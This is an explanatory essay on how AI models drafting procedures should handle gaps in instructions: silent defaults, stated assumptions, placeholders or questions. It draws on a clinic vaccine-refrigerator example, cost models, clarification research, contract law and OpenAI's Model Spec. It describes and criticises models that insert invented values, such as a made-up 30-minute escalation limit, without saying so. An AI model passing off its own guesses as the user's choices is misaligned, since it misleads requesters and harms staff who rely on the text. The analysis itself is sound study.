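# Should an AI model fill gaps in underspecified instructions or flag them?

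## What an instruction can leave out, and what a model can do about it

People ask AI models to write workplace policies, contracts and procedures. These instructions are often underspecified, meaning they leave out something the finished text depends on, such as a deadline or the name of the person in charge. The model can fill this gap with something plausible, or flag it by marking the spot in the text or asking the user. The better choice depends a good deal on who knows the answer and what happens to the text afterwards. Researchers have studied this choice mostly in question answering and coding, and much less in drafting rules.

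### One request with three gaps

Suppose the manager of a small clinic asks a model to write a procedure for staff who find the vaccine refrigerator out of temperature range. The request is clear enough to start on, but the manager hasn't given the range, named anyone to call when the manager is away, or said whether staff may throw out the affected vaccines without approval.

The temperature range is a retrievable detail, meaning the model can find it in the material it has or in public sources. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gives the range for refrigerators as 2°C to 8°C (36°F to 46°F) in its guidance for clinics, the *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit* (2026), and tells staff to check the manufacturer's package insert for each product. A model that looks this up also finds most of the procedure. Staff tell the vaccine coordinator or a supervisor, label the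 exposed vaccines "do not use", move them to correct storage, write down what happened, get the unit back into range, and contact the local immunization program or the manufacturer.

Even here, the right source depends on the country. CDC treats any reading outside the recommended range as an "excursion" that needs immediate action. NHS England's *Cold Chain* guidance asks for no further action after a one-off rise above 8°C that lasts less than 20 minutes, as long as the clinic has installed continuous data loggers. Ten minutes at 9°C during restocking would therefore trigger the procedure in Ohio but might not in Leeds. If the manager hasn't said where the clinic is, the model has to find that out before it can look up the right procedure.

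Whom to call is a requester's fact, meaning that the answer exists but only the requester or her organisation has it. CDC advises every facility to appoint a backup vaccine coordinator who acts when the primary one is absent, so the model can work out that the clinic should have one, but not her name or phone number. The missing name belongs to the escalation path, the part of a procedure that sets out who takes over, and when, if the normal steps fail.

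The question about throwing out stock is at least partly a decision that nobody with authority has yet made. CDC tells staff not to discard exposed vaccines while they wait for advice, and NHS England says clinics should not dispose of any until they have talked to their local immunisation team, so a sentence allowing a nurse to discard warm vaccines on sight would contradict both. The guidance leaves open who in the clinic may approve disposal once the advice has come back, and the manager may never have thought about it. If she hasn't, asking her can only prompt her to make the decision or take it to someone who can.

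A model can't tell a fact the requester knows from a decision that is still open. If an instruction doesn't name the clinic's deputy, the model can't tell whether the clinic has one or never appointed one. One of the blank forms in CDC's *Vaccine Storage and Handling Toolkit Resources* (2026) includes both kinds of gap. It has fifteen numbered rows for emergency contacts, which the clinic fills in from what it knows. Below them, CDC tells the clinic to decide whether staff should contact everyone on the list, only certain people, or just the first person they reach.

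The manager's request omits many other details, such as the title and the typeface, but the staff would act the same way whatever the model picked. A gap is material if how the model fills it changes what people following the text would do, and all three gaps above are material.

Research on AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) makes a similar distinction. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates information that only the user can give from information the agent can look up. The researchers sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and found that 89.1% concerned things to look up and 10.9% things to ask. In one of their examples, an agent asks a traveller for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools. This is over-asking, which means asking about anything clear, trivial or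 retrievable. The 89.1% figure shouldn't be applied to the clinic, because a model drafting a procedure may have only the request to work from, whereas a customer-service agent can check the company's records.

A two-way split also leaves out decisions that nobody has made. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) comes closer, with three kinds of gap: a missing input, a state the agent can't confirm, and a high-impact step nobody has authorised. The disposal question resembles the third, but a model that writes "staff may discard" is giving permission to other people, while the agent in the paper lacks permission for something it is about to do itself.

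### Four ways to respond

Take the gap about the absent manager. The passages below are illustrations, and no clinic should copy them. The first contains a silent default, a value the model supplies without saying that it chose it:

> If the clinic manager is away, call the senior nurse on duty. If there is no answer within 30 minutes, call the medical director.

The model picked the nurse, the half hour and the director, and the passage reads as if the manager had dictated it. Silent defaults are often right, which is partly why they are hard to study. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) ran an information-removal test, which deletes a known detail from a complete request and compares behaviour with and without it. Several models reached correct-looking results by guessing values that they should have confirmed with the user.

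With a stated assumption, the model still supplies a value but identifies it as its own choice:

> If the clinic manager is away, call the senior nurse on duty. [Assumption: the request named no deputy. Confirm or replace.]

A placeholder is a marked blank that someone must fill before use. CDC's fifteen empty rows are placeholders, and in a draft one might look like this:

> If the clinic manager is away, call [deputy's name and phone number: clinic to complete before use].

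Or the model can put a clarifying question, before or during the work:

> Who deals with refrigerator problems when you are away, and on what number can staff reach them?

Each of these has a drawback, even if it only takes up a minute of the manager's time. A model can also treat different gaps in the same document differently. A sensible reply to the clinic might be a full draft that gives 2°C to 8°C and names the source, with marked blanks for the deputy and the person who approves disposal. It could end with one question, asking whether the clinic has decided who approves disposal. The manager could start reading at once, and the question would cover the only point she may have to think about rather than look up.

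Mixed replies like this are hard to measure. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) profiled 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. A simulated user, played by another model, answered questions from information the tested model didn't have. The paper's labels for handling missing information are close to the four responses here. A model may ask and wait, go ahead while asking, go ahead with flagged assumptions, or go ahead with unflagged ones. But the "flagged" label also covers placeholders, and the judge labels only how the model handles the first missing fact that could change the result. The clinic's draft, with its looked-up range, two blanks and one question, would get a single label.

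Song and colleagues have a fifth label, for a model that silently omits the affected part of the work. In the refrigerator procedure, such a model would write the instruction to call the manager and stop there. It would not have invented a deputy, but a nurse who found the manager away still wouldn't know whom to call. "Contact the appropriate person" looks like an instruction but leaves the nurse with much the same problem.

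### Gaps, ambiguities and deliberate discretion

An ambiguity differs from a gap in that the words are present but have more than one reading. The request would have been ambiguous if it had included "tell the manager at once" and the clinic had both a practice manager and a nursing manager. *Who won the last elections?* (Huang, 2025), a thesis on unclear questions put to language models, illustrates the difference with two sentences. "Nora told Sarah that she won the prize" is ambiguous because "she" could refer to either woman. "She's leaving" has a gap because, even once it is clear who she is, the sentence doesn't include the place she is leaving.

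*LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks for AI agents, distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each leading to a complete answer, while an underspecified one can't be completed successfully until somebody supplies what is missing. Huang uses "underspecified" more broadly, to cover ambiguity too. So does *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026), which treats missing components as one type and words with several meanings or referents as another. *AM-Bench* (2026) also uses the broader term, but tests missing and ambiguous information as separate conditions. An overall figure for "underspecified" requests may therefore be largely about ambiguity, so it is worth checking what the figure covers before applying it to a case like a missing phone number.

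According to *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), ambiguity is usually easier to detect than missing information, because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas missing information leaves no such trace. This slightly overstates how easy ambiguity is to detect. When Huang asked Llama 3.3, a model from Meta, "When did we become a unified country?", it answered as if "we" meant the United States. Still, the point holds for drafting, because a model could check the manager's request for every double meaning and not notice that the deputy is missing. To notice that, it has to compare the request with what a refrigerator procedure normally contains.

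A drafter may also deliberately leave something to the reader's discretion. In its one-page guide to temperature excursions, CDC tells staff to start the emergency procedure "if you believe the storage unit has failed", and gives no threshold in degrees or minutes. A model that added one would take away a judgement that CDC meant to leave to staff.

A request can also leave a choice to the listener. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that natural language should not fully replace formal languages, separates true indifference ("use any reasonable color scheme") from cases where the speaker has a preference and expects the listener to infer it. When the speaker is indifferent, any sensible choice will do, and flagging the gap would be a nuisance. The clinic manager does have a preference about the deputy, but she forgot to state it or assumed it was obvious.

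Readers can't always tell whether an instruction is vague because the writer wanted them to use judgement or because the writer left something out, a problem long familiar in medicine. *Developing clinical practice guidelines*, a 2012 paper on how to write recommendations for doctors, objects to phrases such as "if clinically appropriate" because the clinician may not know what would count. It cites a Dutch study in which general practitioners followed vague recommendations 35% of the time and clear ones 67% of the time. Those figures don't separate deliberately vague wording from careless wording, and vague recommendations may also concern harder cases. A writer who wants judgement can make that plain by naming who judges and what they are judging, for example by writing "The vaccine coordinator decides whether the unit has failed" instead of "Take appropriate action".

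### Why rules and procedures are a special case

Someone who asks a chat assistant a question usually reads the answer right away and can correct it if the model has guessed the wrong country. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) draw a similar contrast between one-off chat requests, which succeed if they yield one satisfactory reply, and the standing instructions developers write for a model, which have to work for many inputs the developer hasn't seen. A refrigerator procedure is like a standing instruction, except that people read it. One reader may be a nurse responding to an alarm on a Saturday eight months later.

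If the model states its assumption about the deputy only in the chat, and the manager pastes just the procedure into the staff handbook, other readers won't know that the model assumed anything. The placement of the flag therefore matters, because a bracketed note inside the sentence is copied with it, while a remark below the draft probably won't be.

She also cannot tell an invented number from a real one. NHS England's 20 minutes comes from a health authority and has a condition attached. The 30 minutes in the sample passage was made up, but in a handbook it would look just as official. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian warn that when an agent fills in missing information with defaults, it implicitly makes a decision for the user. In a procedure, that decision also affects staff who had no part in the request. They will assume the clinic chose the 30 minutes, and a supervisor may later hold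 them to it.

Rules also consist largely of conditions (if the manager is away, if the power fails), which models are worst at guessing. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 requirements for three writing and explaining tasks, left some of them out of the prompts, and checked how often models met them anyway. Models reliably guessed the missing requirement in 41.1% of cases overall, but in only 22.9% when it applied only under certain conditions. The models were from 2024 and early 2025, and stronger ones guessed better, so today's rates are likely higher. Conditions may still be difficult to guess, because they deal with corner cases, which are hard to predict.

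Wrong guesses about rare cases are slow to surface, too. Yang and colleagues work out how many independent examples N somebody must inspect to discover an unstated requirement with probability s:

N = log(1 − s) / log(1 − r × v × n)

Here r is the chance that the requirement is relevant to an example, v the chance that the output then violates it, and n the chance that the person notices. Suppose the manager is away for one in ten refrigerator incidents, the invented deputy is always the wrong person, and staff always notice. Then r × v × n is 0.1, and the clinic needs 29 incidents, more than most clinics would want, for a 95% chance of finding the mistake.

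A model that leaves the gap alone passes it on to the reader. *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?* (2026) describes such gaps in the technical documents that govern how devices exchange messages. A device can receive a valid message for which the document prescribes no clear behaviour, even if every sentence in the document is correct. Similarly, the clinic's instructions might cover a refrigerator that is too warm or too cold, but not one with a blank display.

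*Under-specification as the source of ambiguity and vagueness*, a 2022 study, examined 34 procedures for finding patients with a given condition in hospital records. Authors at nine institutions had written them for use at other sites. All 34 contained ambiguity or vagueness because something was left unspecified, and resolving it lengthened the work at the sites that used them. Staff there posted questions on a shared website or e-mailed the author. The nurse with the warm refrigerator has less time than they did. If a model chose the 30 minutes and nobody marked that it had, she also has no author to ask where the number came from.

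## When a guess, a blank or a question costs least

If the model guesses who stands in for the clinic manager without telling her, it saves her a minute today, but a nurse may lose an hour next spring if the guess is wrong. Leaving a blank or asking a question takes more of the manager's time at the start but makes a later mistake less likely. A small calculation makes these options easier to compare, though it works better for some gaps than for others.

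### A price for each response

Let p be the chance that the model's default is right, and H the harm if a wrong value stays in the procedure. Let s be the chance that the manager catches a wrong value before anyone relies on it, and r the cost of correcting it. A silent default costs nothing if it is right. If it is wrong, the clinic pays r when the manager notices and H when she doesn't, so the expected cost is:

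(1 − p) × [s × r + (1 − s) × H]

All the numbers below are invented, and losses are measured in minutes of the clinic's time. Suppose the model guesses that the senior nurse is the deputy and is right 80% of the time. The manager notices 30% of wrong guesses and takes 2 minutes to correct each one, while a wrong name that stays in the handbook wastes 100 minutes. Guessing without flagging it then loses the clinic an average of 0.2 × (0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 100) = 14.12 minutes, nearly all from mistakes nobody caught.

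Stating the assumption doesn't change the guess, but it makes the manager more likely to check it. If the flag raises s to 0.8 and takes a minute to read, the expected loss is 0.2 × (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 100) + 1 = 5.32 minutes.

A placeholder involves no guess. Suppose it takes 3 minutes to fill, and 5% of the time the procedure goes into use with the line still empty, which loses the equivalent of 40 minutes. The expected loss is then 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5 minutes. A wrong name loses more, 100 minutes, because a nurse who sees an empty line knows at once that she has to try someone else. A question takes 6 minutes, counting the interruption and the wait.

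For a gap that matters much less, such as which of two logbooks staff should write the incident in, we can set H to 5.

| Response | Cost when H = 100 | Cost when H = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent default | 14.12 | 0.82 |
| Stated assumption | 5.32 | 1.52 |
| Placeholder | 5 | at least 3 |
| Clarifying question | 6 | 6 |

For the logbook, it is better not to flag the choice, because doing so would take more of the manager's time than preventing the occasional wrong logbook is worth.

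### Which numbers decide the ranking

Subtracting one formula from the other shows when a flag is worth its reading cost. If s′ is the chance of catching a flagged error and a is the cost of reading the flag, a stated assumption beats silence when:

(1 − p) × (s′ − s) × (H − r) > a

With the numbers above, that happens when H is greater than 12. When H is 100, silence is the better choice only if the model guesses right more than about 98% of the time.

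A model's confidence in its guess is relevant only to p. It usually knows much less about s, because it can't see whether the manager checks drafts line by line or pastes them straight into the handbook. If she caught three in four wrong values without any prompting, leaving the guess unflagged would work about as well as flagging it. She may also be more likely to catch one wrong value than another in the same sentence. She would probably notice the wrong deputy, since she knows her own staff, but she has nothing to compare an invented limit of 30 minutes with.

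Each added flag also reduces the attention the manager gives to the others, an effect the formula leaves out because it treats each gap separately. Suppose the draft contains twenty bracketed notes and the manager starts to skim, so that s′ falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Each stated assumption then has a cost of 11.2. If she stops reading the notes altogether, s′ falls back to 0.3 and the cost rises to 15.12, which is worse than silence. So besides taking a minute to read, a flag on the logbook makes the flag on the deputy less likely to work.

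The differences between the placeholder, the stated assumption and the question are too small to mean much. If 6% of blanks stayed empty instead of 5%, the stated assumption would do better than the placeholder, and at about 28% even silence would. The harm of 40 may be too low, since a missing phone number on a Saturday night could leave the nurse with nobody to call. The large gap between silence and the other three when H is 100 is more reliable, as is the case for silence when H is very small.

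The total also doesn't show how the burden is divided. The manager reads the draft, fills in blanks and answers questions, while most of the harm falls on the nurse and the patients. If the manager counts only her own minutes, the silent draft takes 0.12, the stated assumption 1.32, the placeholder 3 and the question 6. She would rank the silent draft first, even though it is the worst option for the clinic in this case. Her satisfaction with a draft is therefore a poor measure of whether the model handled the gap well.

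### What a question is worth

Decision theorists use "value of information" for the gain from learning something before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to AI agents that must choose between asking and acting. For each possible answer, the agent works out what it would do and how well that would turn out, and weights the result by how likely the answer is. The value of the question is the difference from acting now:

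value of a question = expected result of the best action after the answer − expected result of the best action now

The agent asks only if the value of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. A question is worth nothing if every possible answer would lead to the same draft, however uncertain the agent is.

The value of a question also depends on what the finished work is for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026), which turns this idea into a training reward, gives the example of a user who wants a picture of a family at breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the question about the table is probably better. Likewise, the deputy's name is worth asking about in a procedure that staff will follow, but hardly in a sample page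 for a training course.

This is why a fixed rule such as "ask when less than 90% confident" works badly. In the clinic example with H at 100, asking is better than staying silent whenever the model is less than about 91% sure. With H at 5, asking is never better, because even a guess that is certain to be wrong leads to a loss of only 4.1. Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, with several different penalties for asking a question. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

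But their agents could only ask or commit, and the value of a question depends on what the model would otherwise do. A correct answer about the deputy saves the 14.12 minutes that a silent guess would lose, so a question that takes 6 minutes is worth asking. It isn't worth asking if the model could instead leave a placeholder, which takes 5 minutes. Comparisons between asking and silent guessing therefore tend to overstate the value of asking, at least for documents, where a model can also leave a blank.

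*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) studies something closer to a flagged draft, in which the user can correct the agent after it has acted. The system, REVOIR, lists several things the user might want, simulates how the user would answer a question and how they would correct a finished response, and picks the option with the higher net value. In a test on ambiguous questions with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, allowing corrections reduced both the number of questions REVOIR asked and its total of questions and corrections, while both numbers rose with the other methods.

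The clinic formula gives the same result. If the manager catches every error, s is 1 and a silent default takes only 0.4 minutes. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues used a simulated user instructed to correct any answer that didn't match its intent. A nurse following the refrigerator procedure doesn't know what the manager wanted, so she can't make such corrections. Easy correction is a good reason to skip the question only if somebody is likely to notice the error before the text is in use.

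Answers can be wrong too. *CAPTURE* (2026), a study of agents that keep track of a user's preferences, counts the cost of a question as a fixed amount plus the chance that the answer is mistaken. If the manager names a deputy who left last month 3% of the time, the question costs 6 + 0.03 × 100 = 9 instead of 6. Asking is still better than silence, but by less. The 3% is a guess, and *CAPTURE* offers no evidence on how accurate real answers are.

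People seem to decide whether to ask a question in a broadly similar way. Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026), in *Act or Clarify?*, asked 125 people how they would reply to questions such as a customer's "What drinks do you have?". When the list of drinks was long, people asked back more often if they couldn't tell which kind of drink the customer preferred. When it was short, they tended to read out the whole list. Similarly, if only two answers are plausible, a drafting model can write both versions of the sentence and ask the manager to delete one.

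In a second experiment, about 120 people imagined a friend asking for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. They rated asking for clarification about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale when there was some doubt about which cabinet the friend meant than when there was none. More doubt made no further difference. Higher stakes, such as the risk of breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer, also made people more inclined to ask, but the effect was smaller. So people responded to both uncertainty and harm, though less finely than the formula prescribes. They were also rating imagined situations, where asking had no downside for them.

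### Decisions that have no right answer yet

The formula is harder to apply to the question of who may approve disposal of the vaccines. If nobody with authority has decided, there is no correct answer for the default to match, so p has no clear meaning. Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues both assume that the user already has a goal or preference, which the agent must uncover. That assumption fits the deputy's phone number but not a choice the manager has never considered.

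One fix is to redefine p as the chance that the manager would accept the default, but she may accept "the senior nurse may approve disposal" because it is already on the page and sounds sensible. A better definition is the chance that she would have chosen the same thing after thinking it over, although nobody can observe this, and it ignores who has the authority to decide. Even if the model predicted her choice perfectly, the clinic would still have a rule that no one had approved. If the choice belongs to the medical director, the manager's agreement wouldn't settle it either.

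Some questions also take longer to answer than others. Finding a phone number might take six minutes, but a decision about disposal could need a meeting. A placeholder that names the decision ("medical director to decide who approves disposal") lets the rest of the draft go ahead in the meantime, though the main risk is that the meeting never happens.

### Terms that most people would want

Courts have long dealt with missing terms in contracts, and scholars have theories of how to fill them. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied this work to AI, arguing that the goals people give an AI system, like contracts, can't cover every situation. The comparison is useful for drafting, though a court and a drafting model are in quite different positions.

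*Agreeing to Disagree* (Ben-Shahar, 2004) explains that the usual theories of filling gaps in contracts start from the reason for the gap. If the parties left a term out because writing everything down is expensive, the court supplies the term they would have agreed on or, if it can't tell, the term most people in their position would want. Lawyers call this a majoritarian default. For example, if a landlord and a tenant sign a lease that leaves out the rent, and similar properties rent for $3,000 to $5,000 a month, a court following this approach might set the rent at $4,000.

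A default that suits most clinics is right more often than an unusual one, which raises p. A model may also be able to infer what a particular client would want from the rest of a document. *Generative Gap Filling* (Arbel and Hoffman, 2026) reports that language models are good at recovering terms hidden from real contracts.

The legal justification applies less well to AI models. Ben-Shahar notes that the theory relies on parties being able to anticipate what the court will fill in. In the United States, the Uniform Commercial Code sets default terms for sales of goods, so a buyer and seller who say nothing about payment can look up the terms that will apply. Some scholars treat such silence as a form of consent. The clinic manager has no list of the values a model will insert, and the model may insert a different one tomorrow, so her silence can't reasonably count as agreement to 30 minutes.

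Saving drafting time is also a weak reason to fill a gap with a majoritarian default when a model can write another clause in seconds. The harder part is finding out or deciding what the clause should contain, and the default skips that. A judge also usually sees the contract after the deal has gone wrong, when the parties have every reason to disagree about what they meant, whereas a model can ask before anybody has relied on the text. Arguments for filling gaps in court are therefore weaker when applied to drafts.

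### Terms meant to make someone speak up

A gap can also exist because one party hasn't shared something it knows. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner named one remedy "penalty defaults." The law chooses a term the better-informed party won't like, so that party has a reason to write a different one. If the default limits damages for a broken contract to ordinary, foreseeable losses, a buyer who would suffer an unusually large loss has to mention it during negotiations, and the seller then knows to take more care. If the landlord drafted the vague lease, a court might set the rent at $3,000 to encourage landlords to name a price.

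A drafting model could try the same thing. It might write "Nobody may discard vaccines until the manager returns", hoping that the manager would object and name someone who can approve disposal. But the model would be inserting a rule it expected to be wrong. With p at 0 and H at 100, the clinic's average cost would be 6.9 even if the manager caught 95% of such rules, which is more than the cost of a flagged guess or a question. The tactic looks better if the unwelcome rule does little harm when it stays. Keeping labelled vaccines for an extra week may be fairly harmless, but a rule that left staff with no one to call would not be.

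Ayres and Gertner's remedy also works through incentives, but the manager isn't withholding the deputy's name to gain an advantage. She needs a reminder, and a penalty reminds her only if she reads the clause and realises what it would do. If she misses it, the staff bear the penalty.

A placeholder serves the same purpose with less risk, because it prompts the manager for the information and gives staff no false rule to follow in the meantime. Ben-Shahar describes something similar in software, where most settings have a preset but some have none, and the program waits until the user picks an option. A written procedure differs because it can be printed with a blank still in it. A drafting tool could come closer by blocking export of the final version until someone had filled every blank.

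### Gaps left on purpose

Ben-Shahar writes about gaps that both parties know about and leave open because they can't agree yet. They want to keep what they have settled, and each wants a veto over the rest. A judge who fills the gap with a reasonable compromise takes that veto away. If the landlord and tenant wrote "rent to be agreed" and the judge sets the rent at $4,000, neither of them has accepted that figure.

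American law sometimes treats a missing contract term differently if the parties showed that they had left it open. If a sales contract omits when to pay, the Uniform Commercial Code makes payment due when the buyer receives the goods. But if the parties wrote that they would agree on payment later, a court may refuse to enforce the contract.

Ben-Shahar proposes a middle course, in which the party who sues can enforce the deal only on the terms most favourable to the other side. The tenant could enforce the lease at $5,000, and the landlord could enforce it at $3,000. Courts have occasionally done something like this. In one California case, the parties had agreed on the sale of 16 of the seller's 450 acres for $50,000, but not on which 16. When the seller backed out, the court let the buyer enforce the sale, but only for a parcel the seller chose.

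That solution needs two opposed parties and a judge who knows which of them is suing. A nurse can't follow one version of a procedure when the manager enforces it and another when she enforces it herself. Ben-Shahar's broader advice, to choose how to fill a gap according to why it exists, is more useful. Suppose the clinic's two owners have argued about whether the senior nurse may approve disposal, and have put off the decision until next month. A model that writes "the senior nurse may approve disposal" adopts one owner's position. Flagging the sentence as an assumption helps, but that position is still the starting text. A blank that names the open decision favors neither owner.

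Two companies may manage for months with an unsettled clause, but a clinic can't always wait, because its refrigerator could fail tonight. Some gaps of this kind need a temporary rule, preferably one that is easy to reverse. For example, staff could label the exposed vaccines and keep them in correct storage until the owners decide. This is consistent with the CDC and NHS England guidance and rules out neither owner's position. The draft should still mark the rule as temporary.

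All this assumes that the reason for the gap is known. Arbel and Hoffman describe contracts with gaps left because the parties disagreed, shared an understanding that wasn't worth writing down, or didn't think of the problem. They admit that these reasons are hard to tell apart without more information. Arbel and Hoffman also accept that when the parties disagreed, there is no shared preference to recover, though they expect such "true gaps" to be rare. That may hold for negotiated and signed contracts, but a request that a manager types in two minutes involves no negotiation and may well leave more decisions open. Without evidence about why an item is missing, there is some reason to prefer a blank or a question when the item is a matter of authority.

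### A number or a judgement

A model that lacks a threshold can also avoid choosing one by writing "call the medical director promptly" instead of "within 30 minutes". Lawyers would call the 30 minutes a rule and "promptly" a standard. Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) compares their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to settle their content in advance. Standards cost more to use, because people have to work out what they require before acting, and a judge has to do so again afterwards.

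Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clinic needs 30 minutes to settle on a sensible time limit, and that each nurse who reads "promptly" spends 2 minutes working out what it means. The rule becomes worthwhile after 15 incidents, or sooner if nurses sometimes judge badly. For something that happens once in ten years, the standard may be better.

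This comparison changes when a model does the drafting. A rule takes work to write because the drafter has to find the right number, but a model can write "within 30 minutes" without doing any of that work.

Vague wording doesn't solve the problem. The manager is even less likely to notice "promptly" than a wrong number, because it gives no specific time that she could recognize as wrong. Unless she meant to leave the timing to the nurse, the model has still filled the gap without telling her.

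*Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) argues that standards such as "reasonable" can fill the gaps in what people tell AI systems to do, as they do in contracts. That argument applies to the manager's instruction to the model. Telling a model to fill gaps reasonably may improve its choices, but it doesn't follow that the model should write "reasonable" in the text it hands to staff. When the parties to a contract disagree about the word, courts and trade customs determine what it means. In the clinic, the first person with any authority to interpret "promptly" may be a supervisor, days after the nurse had to act on it.

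## What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a long document on how they want their models to behave, and each company uses its document in training. OpenAI's document for its GPT models is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's document for Claude is called Claude's constitution. Both are good evidence of what the companies want when a request has gaps, but weak evidence of what the models do. In the Model Spec of 27 October, OpenAI (2025) admits that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made the same admission a year later about a rewritten version.

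OpenAI revises the Spec every few months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list the addition of rules for agents that act in the world in September 2025, and further updates in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The rewritten version is dated 29 October 2026. The rules in the next two parts come from the 27 October 2025 version unless another date is given.

### Answer first, and name the guess

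When a user's intent is unclear, OpenAI wants the model to give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", state its assumptions, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI doesn't define "robust" or "safe" here. Presumably, a robust answer works under several readings of the request, and a safe guess does little damage if it's wrong.

If the clinic manager hasn't said which country she is in, the model could still write a robust refrigerator procedure by telling staff to act on any temperature outside 2°C to 8°C. That follows CDC's guidance and is at worst stricter than NHS England's. The missing deputy is harder to handle because no name works for every clinic. Only something like "contact the appropriate person" would be right for every clinic, so if a model tries too hard to be robust, its answer may be useless to the nurse.

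The same document discourages unnecessary or trivial questions. Models should instead assume that users have goals and preferences like those of "an average, reasonable human being". This is close to the majoritarian default in contract law. The assumption helps with preferences, such as whether the procedure should use numbered steps, but not with facts such as a phone number, which a model can't infer from what an average person would want.

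OpenAI also has a separate rule on the subject. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists it as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" and says it was a guideline in that earlier version of the spec. OpenAI gives instructions five levels of authority, which from highest to lowest are root, system, developer, user and guideline. A developer or user has to override a user-level default explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline. In OpenAI's example, someone who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing.

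If a company sells a drafting tool to clinics and instructs the model to return only the finished document, it has probably overridden the guideline on asking questions, even if nobody at the company had questions in mind. The broader advice about making safe guesses and stating assumptions would still apply, because it is in a root-level section, which developers can't override. But the phrase "as appropriate" gives the model plenty of room to decide that a note about assumptions doesn't belong in the output of a document-only tool.

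Automated use makes this worse. OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, told models to ask when a live user's request was materially unclear, but to respond without asking by default if the developer had marked the session as non-interactive. The 2025 version describes why a model may be unable to distinguish the two cases. Some developers feed the model's output straight into other software, which typically needs a precise format, and a model reached through OpenAI's programming interface can't detect whether there is a separate end user. If a hospital group has a model write forty procedures overnight, a question about the deputy doesn't reach anyone who can answer it and might end up in the file as the text of the procedure.

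### Agreeing on the scope of a task

For longer tasks, OpenAI requires a "scope of autonomy" that the user and the model both understand. It covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, what side effects are acceptable (money spent, data used), and when the model has to stop and ask. A product can build in this scope, for example with a setting that a programmer switches on to apply code changes automatically, or the model can negotiate it at the start.

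The main example of a negotiated scope is a business trip. A user asks the model to plan a trip from San Francisco to London for 15 to 18 March, with a hotel near Canary Wharf, and to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model replies with a short list and asks whether it sounds right. The list includes the dates, three nights in a hotel, transfers, a total budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour limit for making the reservations. It also includes the sentence "I'll assume you prefer non-stop."

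The three nights follow from the dates, and the model labels the preference for non-stop flights as an assumption. But the user never mentioned $4,000 or 24 hours, and the model presents both in the same way as the dates she did give. These aren't quite silent defaults, because she gets a chance to object, but she has to notice that the numbers are new. A traveller would probably notice a budget she hadn't set, but a clinic manager might miss "escalate after 30 minutes" in a list of eight items, particularly if the other seven came from her.

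OpenAI says a good scope should "resolve the most consequential uncertainties" about what the user wants while avoiding unnecessary interruptions. It also warns that asking users to confirm several trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything. They would pay less attention to each request, which is also why twenty bracketed notes were less useful than one in the clinic calculation.

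### Stronger caution before irreversible steps

The advice to guess gets weaker as mistakes become harder to undo. When a model is acting as an agent and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to "err on the side of caution" and limit the expected irreversible damage from a misunderstanding. If the user seems to have made a mistake, such as forgetting a "not", the model should lean towards asking before it does anything potentially damaging.

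The example is a user who wants to clear out an inbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting six months of old promotional emails. In the preferred reply, the model offers to show the list of newsletters before unsubscribing and to archive the old emails instead of deleting them. It doesn't refuse or ask a string of questions. Making the action reversible reduces the need to find out exactly what the user meant.

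If the model is still uncertain, it may make reasonable assumptions, as long as the result would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios and avoids significant risks nobody approved. OpenAI's list of side effects includes spending money, sending emails, deleting files and modifying external documents. OpenAI also asks models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and to "non-users", which in the clinic would include the nurse.

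OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) tied these rules together, describing the chain of command as covering underspecified instructions and how to fill in details while controlling side effects. So the company does treat gaps as a problem in their own right. But its worked examples on scope and side effects are mostly about actions, such as booking, deleting and sending, and a procedure is a different sort of output.

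### What OpenAI changed in October 2026

The 29 October 2026 version of the Model Spec puts more weight on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values to handle situations "their instructions don't explicitly address", while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. On its own, this explanation could encourage a model to fill more gaps itself.

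Other parts of the new version favor the opposite approach. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and reports that the model should cover the different readings of an ambiguous question if it can, ask for clarification as needed, and check with users when it expects they might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI also moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move but thinks the new document is similar to the old one in practice.

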